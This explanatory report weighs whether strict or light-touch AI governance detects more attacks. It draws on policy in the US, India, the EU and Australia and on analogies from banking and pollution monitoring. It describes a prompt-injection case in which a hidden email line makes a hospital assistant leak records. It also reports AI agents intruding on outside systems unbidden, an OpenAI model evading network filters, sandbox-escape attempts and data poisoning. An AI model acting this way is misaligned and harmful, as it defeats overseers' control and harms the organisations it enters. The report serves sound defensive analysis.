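# Whether strict AI governance detects more attacks than light-touch governance

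## What counts as an AI attack, as detection, and as strict or light-touch rules

AI governance is the set of laws, standards and company practices that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). A growing part of it concerns security. Attackers target AI systems and use AI to attack other targets, and during 2026 AI systems broke into outside computers without anyone telling them to. The worry is greatest for critical systems, meaning those whose failure endangers life, essential services or financial stability, such as power grids, hospitals and payment networks.

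Governments disagree about what to demand of the firms that develop AI and the operators that run it. Strict rules legally require them to monitor their systems, test them, open them to auditors or report incidents, and penalise those that fail to comply. Under light-touch rules, they follow voluntary commitments, guidance or general duties, choose their own methods and face little or no inspection. No published study appears to have compared detection of AI attacks under the two regimes. Most of the evidence comes from older cybersecurity rules, comparable fields such as finance, and a handful of AI incidents that companies chose to disclose.

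### Three kinds of AI attack

An attack on an AI system exploits a weakness in the AI itself. The standard example is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in text that the system will read, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them as if its user had typed them. An assistant that sorts a hospital's mail, for instance, might read a message with a hidden line telling it to forward patient records. Forwarding them would not look like a break-in, because the assistant has permission to send email and does so all day. India's national cybersecurity agency, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), lists prompt injection among the risks that auditors may need to examine in AI assistants, according to Legal 500's *CERT-In's AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026).

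Attacks carried out with AI hit ordinary targets but use AI to do some or all of the work. According to an article in the National Law Review, a US legal news site, in July 2026 an AI agent (a system that plans and takes actions on a computer by itself) exploited several software flaws, worked out how to combine them, and carried out a ransomware attack, including writing the ransom note. Nobody has named the victim. The same article cites an incident-response firm's account of a lone attacker who used AI agents to extort a large company in under 72 hours, work that would once have taken weeks.

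An AI agent can also intrude on a system without anyone ordering it to. One agent was doing research with information from an American company when it went beyond its task and reached sensitive data at an IT services firm in Noida, near Delhi, that had once done back-office work for the American company. The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents* describes that case and another, in which agents picked up an Indian company's passwords because someone had stored them in plain text. The models came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

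Who can notice an attack depends on its kind. An attack carried out with AI leaves roughly the same traces as a human intruder, only faster, so evidence from older cybersecurity rules should apply to it fairly well. That evidence applies less well to prompt injection, where the traces look like normal work. When an AI agent intrudes without anyone ordering it to, the developer often has the best record of what happened because it holds the agent's logs, and the victim may have nothing. *CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth*, an opinion piece in The Quint, makes this point about the Indian cases: none of the victims noticed the intrusions, and they learned of them because the model providers disclosed them.

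### Detection rate, false alarm rate and dwell time

The detection rate is the share of real attacks that the defender notices. If a hospital suffers ten attacks in a day and its staff notice nine, the rate is 90%. A monitor could catch every attack by flagging everything, so the detection rate should be reported with the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless events that the defender flags as attacks. Suppose the hospital's network produces a million harmless events a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. Staff then face 1,000 false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A law that required more monitoring without regard to that ratio could cause staff to miss attacks they would otherwise have noticed.

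A comparison between countries also has to specify whether an attack counts as detected when the victim notices it, when the developer does, or when anyone does. In the Indian intrusions, according to The Quint, the victims detected none of the attacks. The developers detected some, but no outsider can calculate their detection rate.

Dwell time is the time between an attacker's entry and discovery, so it can be measured only for attacks that someone eventually finds. A firm might find four intrusions, each after ten days, then install better monitoring and find a fifth intruder who had been inside for 210 days. Its average dwell time would rise from 10 days to 50, even though its security had improved. A falling average can mean that the firm is finding intruders sooner, or that the long-hidden ones are still hidden.

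An attack with a short dwell time can still last for hours. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model in training got around its network filters and contacted a public chatbot outside. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic kill switch then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Detection had worked. Escalation means passing an alert to someone with the power and duty to act on it, and the first step of that seems to have worked too. Rules about monitoring would therefore have changed little here, but a rule requiring firms to test their kill switches might have helped.

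### Why incident counts cannot rank regimes

It is tempting to skip all this and compare how many incidents each country reports. Two invented countries show what goes wrong.

| | Attacks suffered | Detected | Reported | Detection rate | Share of detected attacks reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 100 | 40 | 20 | 40% | 50% |
| Country B | 100 | 60 | 55 | 60% | 92% |

A newspaper that has only the reports will print 20 against 55, and B will look almost three times worse. B is the better defended of the two. The published number is a product of three others:

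reported incidents = attacks × detection rate × share of detected attacks reported

Only the reported count is public. A high count may come from many attacks, good detection or honest reporting, and readers cannot tell which from the count alone. Comparing countries with different laws is harder still, because a legal duty to report directly affects how many detected attacks are reported. If country A passed a law tomorrow that made its firms report everything they detect, its count would double from 20 to 40 even if they detected no more attacks than before. It would be wrong for opponents of the law to cite that rise as proof of failure, or for supporters to cite it as proof of success.

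*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were working through tens of thousands of episodes in which models had misbehaved. The total includes both successful and failed attempts, from both tests and real use, and it depends on how often anyone looked. Anthropic found that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in 1.5% of runs in a test where the task could not be done any other way. At that rate, a million runs would yield 15,000 attempts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* also notes that developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a small failure rate is enough to produce a total this large. A developer that ran fewer tests, or read fewer of its logs,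 would record fewer incidents.

The number of recorded incidents also depends on how willing companies are to publish them. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), OpenAI announced on 16 September that it would start to report and investigate "misalignment", its term for AI actions that go against what people intended. It disclosed six instances in that announcement, and further disclosures followed within days. A monthly count of OpenAI's public incidents would rise steeply in September, partly because of the new policy.

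One way around the problem is to stage attacks, so that their number is known in advance. Financial supervisors do this with threat-led tests, in which a red team (people or programs used to attack a system to find its weaknesses) copies the methods of real attackers against live systems, usually without warning the defenders. Another way is to compare firms covered by a rule with similar firms that are not. Both methods are harder for a regulator than counting reports, and no country has yet published results from either one comparing AI attacks under strict and light-touch rules.

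### Light-touch rules in the United States

The federal government of the United States is the clearest example of the light-touch approach. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, shortly after the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing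 the model to other trusted partners.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The National Law Review article on the July attacks wrongly calls the 30-day access a "requirement". Other parts of the order are stricter. Federal civilian agencies are to receive binding directives on their own cyber defence, and the attorney general must give priority to prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer. The prosecution instruction suits attacks that people carry out with AI, but it is a poor fit for an intrusion that nobody ordered, since there may be no one who meant to break in.

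By May 2026 Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all voluntarily agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine models before release, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Outsiders know much less about the framework that followed from the June order. The White House finalised it in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Tests of this sort measure what a model could do in an attacker's hands. The results can help a potential target, such as a hospital, anticipate attacks, but they don't show whether it would detect one.

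The White House Accord on Super Intelligence bears more directly on detection. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI.) Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. Its signatories committed themselves to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as well as the chance that a model hacks into systems in unintended ways;
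- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls, the monitoring and the detection mechanisms independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports of both and sees that someone acts on them.

On paper, the Accord is close to what a strict regime would demand, but a company that does not comply faces no consequences. A commentary in the National Law Review notes that the Accord has no penalties, supervising agency or government certification, sets no standards for who may serve as auditor or what the auditor must test, and does not require the results to be published. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Trump calling the pact "morally binding" and praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

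The deadlines came later, after a meeting on 3 December, when the White House said that the companies would form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and would have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* also reports a softer commitment for boards, whose independent committees "will aim to" meet by the January date to review compliance. As of early December 2026, the first deadline has not passed, and the Accord has no record on detection.

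The Accord's other weakness is its limited coverage. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir came to the White House but did not sign. No hospital, bank or utility signed either. The Accord's wording extends to companies that deploy frontier models, a far larger group than those that train them, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) leaves open whether deployers will adopt it.

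The same firm places the Accord in a series of voluntary commitments going back to those President Biden obtained in 2023, and points out that states have meanwhile adopted binding requirements. Several now require transparency plans and reports of critical incidents, and Illinois requires safety audits. The federal position may also shift. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that a task force Trump announced in October will consider whether AI developers should be legally required to tell the government about breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. The task force has 120 days to report.

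### Stricter rules in India, the European Union and Australia

CERT-In's AI Security Auditing Guidelines, published on 4 November 2026, cover AI systems that organisations build, buy or operate in India, along with foreign systems that process Indian data or serve Indian users. An organisation scores each system from one to four on eight factors, including the harm it could do, its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and how reversible the damage would be. The scores place the system in one of four tiers. They are meant to capture the risk before any controls, so existing safeguards do not by themselves justify a lower tier. Some features move a system to a higher tier whatever its score, for instance privileged access to live systems or the lack of a reliable way to stop it.

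Under CERT-In's guidelines, a system's risk tier determines how closely it is checked. A low-risk system needs only a self-assessment or a basic internal review. A moderate-risk system needs an independent audit at least once a year by a firm on CERT-In's approved list, and a high-risk system also needs security testing. Critical systems are monitored continuously and, as Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* reports, must undergo red-team exercises every year. Two or more critical findings trigger a new audit within three months. Reports disagree on some details. Aryan's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* says all nine audit areas apply to every tier, while The Quint says only governance and security apply to low-risk systems. For every tier, organisations must keep logs for 180 days and report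 AI security incidents to CERT-In within six hours.

The guidelines are worded as obligations throughout but name no legal provision, starting date or penalty. By contrast, Legal 500 observes that CERT-In's general audit guidelines of July 2025 set out their authority and binding effect. Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI* reports that the new document binds only the auditors on CERT-In's list, and quotes an official who described it as material "for auditors to use" when they examine a large company's AI. The six-hour deadline and the 180-day logs are clearly binding, but under directions that CERT-In issued in 2022. The tiers, continuous monitoring and yearly attack exercises are therefore, for now, closer to guidance that auditors apply, and India should not be classed as a strict regime without that qualification.

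The six-hour limit starts when an organisation notices an incident, so an organisation that notices nothing misses no deadline. It is unclear from the rule's wording whether a deadline also encourages firms to look harder for incidents or to avoid finding them. In early 2023, less than a year after the original rule took effect, replies to right-to-information requests showed that only 15 entities had reported within the limit, and CERT-In said it held no data on overall compliance. Because the number of incidents is unknown, the low figure could reflect very poor compliance or very few detections, and probably reflects some of both.

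The European Union has the most developed strict regime for AI, but most of the provisions relevant to this report are not yet in force. The AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems, a class that includes AI in critical infrastructure, credit and medical devices. Three of its articles effectively impose detection duties, although the Act does not call them that. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Article 15 requires them to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use or output. Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to monitor their operation and keep the logs for at least six months.

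The EU AI Act's requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was that the technical standards firms would have used to show compliance were not ready. Duties for general-purpose models were not delayed and have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office can now inspect firms and impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing infringements, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

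Nobody can yet observe how the high-risk duties affect the detection rate of a European grid operator or hospital, because no operator is under them. European incident figures from 2026 and most of 2027 will not show the effect either. It will also appear slowly, because systems of a type already lawfully on the market before the new dates can stay there without the extra duties as long as their design does not materially change. For some years, similar systems with and without the duties will therefore run side by side. Researchers could use this for a quasi-experiment, a study that compares groups a rule did and did not reach without assigning them at random. They would have to allow for the fact that systems outside the duties will tend to be older.

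On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI companies, but there is no legislative text yet. A new regulator would enforce the protections and could impose "significant penalties". The companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, notify the government of incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) shows that the announcement leaves most of the legal details open, including who counts as a frontier company, what counts as an incident, how fast "rapidly" is, and when the obligations begin.

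The trigger was an intrusion that nobody ordered, in which OpenAI agents entered an Australian government health website. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the agency concerned. A government review, released on the day of the announcement, made 18 recommendations, including that ministers consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving AI agents. The government accepted them. Its plan targets developers, as the Accord does, and places no new duties on most organisations that only use AI.

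### The argument over compulsion

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the US House on 10 November 2026. The bill would make the voluntary access under the June order mandatory. Before releasing a covered model, or deploying one after substantial changes, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to look for capabilities that might enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could then generally release the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations.

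Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk. He grants that private testers are useful to developers, but says they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The Accord's history gives another reason for mandatory rules, since a promise covers only the companies that choose to make it, and several large companies that were present did not.

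The administration opposes strict rules mainly on the grounds that they hold back innovation. In the June order, Trump credits American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". He also argues that working closely with industry gets the best and most secure technology deployed rapidly against threats. On this view, a slow approval process hurts defenders, who need new models to find and patch flaws before attackers exploit them. At the signing of the Accord, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict." David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the Accord too, but called it only "a start".

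A more technical objection is that rules go out of date. Developers know things about their systems that regulators do not, and a law that prescribes each safeguard may be obsolete by the time it applies. The European delay partly supports this, since legislators there set duties and dates before the standards existed and then had to move the dates. But the objection applies more to detailed rules than to compulsion itself. The National Law Review commentary on the Accord, which raises the objection, also suggests that a law could require effective controls and independent testing while letting companies choose the methods. Such a law would still be strict, because companies that ignored it would face consequences.

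Gottheimer and Lawler have tried to address the complaint about delay in the bill itself, by letting the developer release the model if the government does not finish its review in the time allowed. This limits the delay, but it also makes the value of the review depend on whether the reviewing agency has enough staff to finish in time. Gottheimer has raised the same concern about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend water systems, hospitals and grids, and he wants Congress to fund and staff it properly. According to Mother Jones, Trump had earlier cut a third of the agency's workforce.

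## How compulsory monitoring can raise detection, and where it fails

Most monitoring duties, including those in the EU's AI Act and CERT-In's rules, begin with logs. Logs help stop an attack only if software picks the suspicious entry out of the harmless ones, an analyst reads and understands the alert, and the analyst then reaches someone who can shut the attacker out.

### Four steps from the log to the response

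A simple model treats monitoring as a chain of four shares: the share of attacks that the system logs, the share of those that the detector flags, the share of flagged attacks that an analyst reads well enough to recognise, and the share of recognised attacks that the analyst escalates. If every escalated attack is stopped, then:

chance of stopping an attack = logged × flagged × read × escalated

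Suppose a grid operator starts with the shares in the top row below, and a new law then changes some of them. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| | Logged | Flagged | Read | Escalated | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 17% |
| Duty to log nearly everything | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 27% |
| Same duty, analysts overloaded | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 15% |
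| Duty to log and to escalate | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 48% |

The logging duty raises the detection rate by ten percentage points if nothing else changes. If the extra alerts cut the share that analysts read well from 70% to 40%, the operator detects slightly fewer attacks than it would without the law. A duty to escalate, with no extra logging, would raise the detection rate from 17% to 30%.

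The overload in the third row can easily happen. When logging rises from 60% to 95%, the detector has over 50% more records to search and will probably raise over 50% more alerts. The same team of analysts can then read only 44% of the alerts instead of 70%, and the chance of stopping an attack returns to 17%. Extra logging therefore gains nothing if staffing stays fixed. It helps if the operator hires more analysts or ranks alerts better, and it does harm if the new records are noisier than the old ones.

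The detection rate is the product of the logged, flagged and read shares, so this operator starts at 34%. Half of the attacks that its staff notice still go ahead because nobody with the power to stop them hears about them in time, which a regulator that looked only at detection would miss.

The model rests on two simplifications that matter for AI. The first is that an escalated alert leads to a stop. In OpenAI's run of 20 September it did not, because the kill switch failed. The second is that the same share of attacks is flagged whatever their type, although a detector may do well against a noisy intruder and badly against prompt injection. If the detector flags only 20% of prompt injections, the operator stops 12% of them even with both duties in force.

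### Rare attacks and common false alarms

Analysts run short of time mainly because attacks are rare. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant handles a million sessions, 100 of which are attacks. A detector that flags 90% of the attacks and only 1% of the harmless sessions raises 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so about one alert in 112 is a real attack. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all takes about 840 hours, or five months of one person's working time.

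If p is the share of sessions that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the detector flags and f the false alarm rate, then:

share of alerts that are real = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

When p is this small, the false alarm rate f matters much more than the detection rate d. Raising d from 90% to 99% catches nine more attacks but doesn't change the number of false alarms. Cutting f from 1% to 0.1% removes about 9,000 alerts, so that one alert in 12 is real and reviewing them all takes about 90 hours.

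If a rule sets only a minimum detection rate, the cheapest way to comply is to make the detector more sensitive, so that it flags more attacks and more harmless activity, and leave analysts to handle the extra alerts.

### What suspicion reports from banks show

For decades, the law has required banks to monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones, and has punished them for failing to report. Money laundering, like an AI attack, is uncommon and looks much like ordinary business.

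*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models how heavy fines affect such a system. A bank handles a transaction that has a small chance of being money laundering. If the bank pays for monitoring, it receives a signal, high or low, that is right more often than not. It can then file a report, which also costs money. The government sees whether the bank filed a report, but not how suspicious the bank was. It decides how hard to investigate, and fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report. It does not fine the bank for reporting an honest customer.

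When fines are very low, the bank does not monitor. When fines are moderate, it monitors and reports only the transactions with a high signal, as the government wants. When fines are too high, it reports every transaction, and the reports become useless because they no longer separate suspicious transactions from the rest.

The ceiling follows from the bank's position when the signal is low. Filing a report costs c. Staying silent risks the fine F, multiplied by the chance β that the transaction is laundering after all and by the chance I that the government finds out. The bank files needlessly once β × I × F exceeds c, so the ceiling is:

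highest useful fine = c / (β × I)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. After a low signal, the chance of laundering is about 0.11%. If a report costs $100 and the government would uncover 5% of unreported cases, the ceiling is about $1.8 million. When a crime becomes more harmful, the government investigates harder and uncovers more unreported cases, so I rises and the ceiling falls. Legislators may naturally respond to the worse threat by raising fines, but this can push the fines above the ceiling.

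American figures fit the model. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) fined institutions $0.1 million in 2002 and $35 million in 2004 for neglecting these reports. Annual filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999. Takáts describes this evidence only as consistent with the model, and a stronger claim would be hard to support. Prosecutors may have changed their priorities after the attacks of September 2001, and the decline in prosecutions began before FinCEN levied any of these fines, although other penalties had been rising since 1996.

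*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) tested the same worry more directly in Italy and did not find the effect. It followed 736 banks through 2012 and 2013, when supervisors inspected 325 of them. It compared how the number of reports from each inspected bank changed, from the quarter before its inspection to the quarter after, with the change at uninspected banks weighted to be similar. Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports. Italy's financial intelligence unit rates every report for risk, and high-risk reports grew about as much as low-risk ones, so by that measure the extra reports were as useful, on average, as the old ones.

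Nearly all of the increase came from inspections that led to formal action, from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. Inspections that ended without formal action had little measurable effect. The share of reports that the banks themselves labeled high-risk also rose by about seven percentage points, but the mix of risk levels in the unit's ratings did not change significantly. The banks may have believed they were finding worse cases, or they may have wanted to look diligent.

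The two studies may be compatible. Italian supervisors also punish missed reports, but they often only reprimanded a bank after an inspection, so the Italian banks may have been in Takáts's middle range. The Italian result is stronger evidence because it compares banks with one another instead of inferring a cause from national trends. However, supervisors did not choose banks at random, and a high rating is an analyst's opinion, which may not lead to a conviction. The study also cannot give a detection rate, because nobody knows how much laundering the banks missed.

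Banks in the United States must also report any cash transaction above $10,000 in a day, whether or not it looks suspicious. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, counted about 167 million of these reports between 2014 and 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. The Treasury set the threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. An adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and would have removed at least 90% of the reports every year since 2014. A numerical threshold in an AI rule could become outdated in the same way, and probably faster, because the number of actions that AI agents take is growing much faster than prices.

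Banks rarely learn which of their suspicious activity reports helped law enforcement. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually keep no data on how useful the reports are, so FinCEN has little feedback to give banks. Banks cannot improve their detection much without that feedback, and an AI developer would have the same difficulty if it reported incidents to an agency that never responded.

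Unread records can still be useful. *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that criminal investigators at the US tax authority use banks' filings in nearly every case. Yet suspicion reports started only 11.7% of the authority's investigations, and cash reports 9.2%, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of these rules. The filings mostly help investigators who already suspect someone. Compulsory AI logs may well turn out the same, letting an investigator reconstruct an intrusion months later but doing little to help anyone notice it at the time.

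The comparison with banks only partly holds, because a bank sends its reports to the government, which does most of the work of sorting them. A hospital that monitors its own AI has to read its own false alarms, so it has good reason to keep them down. The flood of reports that Takáts describes is therefore a greater danger when organisations must report suspicious AI behaviour to an agency than when they must monitor it internally.

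### Monitoring on a known schedule

Air pollution monitoring provides clearer evidence about a different weakness, because a researcher could observe what happened while the official monitors were off. Under the US Clean Air Act, many sites measure particle pollution only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates in advance. Counties that exceed the limits face costly restrictions.

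In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings of the air around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013 and found that pollution was about 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. Weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the likely cause, and several checks support this. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day or around monitors for pollutants with no legal limit. Around sites that closed, the gap disappeared after the closure, even though the six-day calendar continued.

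The gap was close to zero when a county had recently recorded clean air, but over 7% after a month in which fine-particle pollution exceeded the annual limit. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap. They can issue public warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy, and they were about 10% more likely to begin one on a monitoring day.

More frequent measurement appears to have helped. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou found signs that some of these sites could still be gamed. But according to the agency's 1993 figures, running a site daily cost about $41,000 a year, compared with about $21,000 on the six-day schedule.

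The people who adjusted their behaviour here were the regulated parties, who wanted a clean record. The closest parallel is an operator that reads its alerts carefully in the weeks before an audit and less carefully afterwards. An outside attacker would also prefer the unmonitored hours if it could find out when they were, but Zou's figures don't show how large that effect would be. The study also compares only monitored and unmonitored days, so places with part-time monitoring may still be cleaner than they would be with none.

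A firm that runs its own monitors can switch them off, as well as behave better on the days they record. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, developed a statistical test for monitors that shut down when pollution is likely to be high. They applied it to more than 1,300 American monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters that fitted the pattern. Companies that run AI usually keep their own logs, so a logging duty would be stronger if it treated an unexplained gap as an incident in itself.

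### What industrial operators can and cannot log

Critical systems often lack the monitoring needed to raise an alert in the first place. Power stations, waterworks and factories run on operational technology, the computers and controllers that operate physical equipment. Much of it is old and keeps few records. Dragos' *OT Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) estimates that fewer than 10% of operational technology networks worldwide have meaningful monitoring. Dragos sells such monitoring, so the estimate deserves some caution, but independent figures also point to large gaps.

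Christopher (2025) surveyed 330 professionals for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, in *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*. Only 13% said they could see every stage of an attack on their industrial systems, from first entry to physical effect, and 42% reported partial visibility with major gaps. Just under half had any detection tools specific to industrial equipment. According to the SANS Institute, the gaps are largest near the controllers and process equipment, where an attacker can do physical harm.

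Dragos' *Launched* (2026) explains that without live monitoring of network traffic, an operator cannot later establish what happened, because the evidence disappears once a command has gone to the machine. About 30% of the incidents that Dragos investigated in 2025 began with an operational problem that the owners could not explain. In many of those cases, nobody had collected the data needed to tell whether an attacker was involved, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*.

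The same findings from Dragos show weaknesses further along the chain:

- Only 46% of its assessments found adequate network monitoring.
- In 56% of its penetration tests, in which hired testers break in, the testers misused legitimate tools already on the network without setting off an alert.
- 82% of organisations had no clear criteria for when an operational anomaly should lead to a cyber investigation.

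These figures are shares of Dragos' clients and tests, not of attacks, so they cannot go into the four-step formula. The last figure is the worst of the three, and a rule could address it without new sensors. An instructor at the SANS Institute describes the same problem from visits to substations, ports and factories, where staff lost time during incidents because they did not know who had authority to isolate a control system.

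The survey also found that 72% of organisations with at least one site under compulsory security rules had invested more in logging, monitoring and detection because of those rules. Regulated and unregulated sites had about the same rate of incidents, but regulated sites had roughly half as many financial losses and safety impacts. This comparison is about as close as the industrial evidence comes to a direct answer, but it is weak. Only 22% of respondents had an incident, which is about 73 organisations if all 330 answered. About 13% of incidents led to losses or compromised data and 8% to a safety risk, so the halving is based on a handful of cases. Regulated sites are also likely to be larger and better funded.

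Any count of incidents is ambiguous, so the equal incident rates could mean that the rules did nothing for detection, or that they prevented some attacks and helped detect others. Detection times do not resolve this either. Of the organisations that had an incident, 49% discovered it within a day and 17% took more than a month, but both figures omit intrusions that nobody has found yet.

Firms also improve their monitoring voluntarily. In the same survey, 58% of respondents had updated their detection rules after receiving intelligence about new threats, which most of them get from vendors, public reports or their peers. A strict regime should get credit only for what it adds to these voluntary improvements.

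The clearest new monitoring duty applies to the North American power grid. Older rules focused on the boundary of a grid operator's network, so an intruder who got past it with a stolen password could move around inside with little risk of discovery. On 26 June 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved CIP-015-1, a standard that also requires operators to monitor traffic inside the boundary. According to Certrec's *Why CIP-015-1 Matters*, operators must choose data feeds based on risk, look for anomalies, retain the relevant data and protect it from tampering.

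The standard covers the systems whose failure would harm the grid most, along with medium-impact systems that have outside network connections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025). The standard's text, *CIP-015-1*, exempts operators with neither kind. It was written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid. The requirements become enforceable from 1 October 2028, according to Brooks's *NERC CIP-015-1 Is Approved*. The wait is long because some power plants may need scheduled outages or upgrades before they can install the monitoring, and extra testing so that the work does not endanger the generators, according to NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024).

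FERC approved the standard and identified a gap in it on the same day. NERC's *Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision* records that the standard left out certain systems that sit outside the boundary and control electronic and physical access. These include firewalls, login gateways and door-control servers, all of which are useful to an intruder. FERC ordered an extension, which NERC's board adopted on 17 June 2026, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standards* (2026) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* reports that FERC has since approved the extension, which also covers shared virtual servers.

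The grid rule should help most against attacks that use AI and AI agents that stray into a network, because both have to send traffic across the network. Its effect on detection won't show before late 2028, except at operators that install the monitoring early.

### Monitoring AI inside critical systems

Network monitoring is much less effective when the attack works through an AI system that is a legitimate part of the network. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, describes a hypothetical but realistic case. A grid operator uses an AI assistant that draws on manuals, incident tickets and vendor notices. An attacker alters one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. A tired operator with too many alerts and too little time accepts it.

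The network log of this attack would show an authorised person giving a permitted command. To detect the attack, the grid company would need to record which documents the assistant had retrieved, whether anyone had changed them and what the assistant recommended. The vendor holds some of that information. Thapa and colleagues list black-box suppliers, old equipment, incomplete data and short testing windows among the conditions that AI security research tends to assume away. A duty placed only on the operator would therefore miss part of the record unless the law or the contract also required the vendor to supply it.

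In hospitals, one strict rule can interfere with another. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks in which an insider adds corrupted examples to a medical AI's training data. In the studies it reviews, 100 to 500 corrupted examples were often enough for an attack to succeed, whatever the size of the dataset. In one of its hypothetical cases, 250 doctored images among a million cause a system to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients.

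Each missed cancer looks like an ordinary error, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many patients, preferably across several hospitals. American and European privacy laws can restrict this comparison. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection would commonly take six to 12 months and sometimes years. This is their judgement about constructed scenarios, because they had no documented attacks to measure, but the legal conflict exists however long detection takes. A monitoring duty for medical AI would need to state which patient data the monitor may use.

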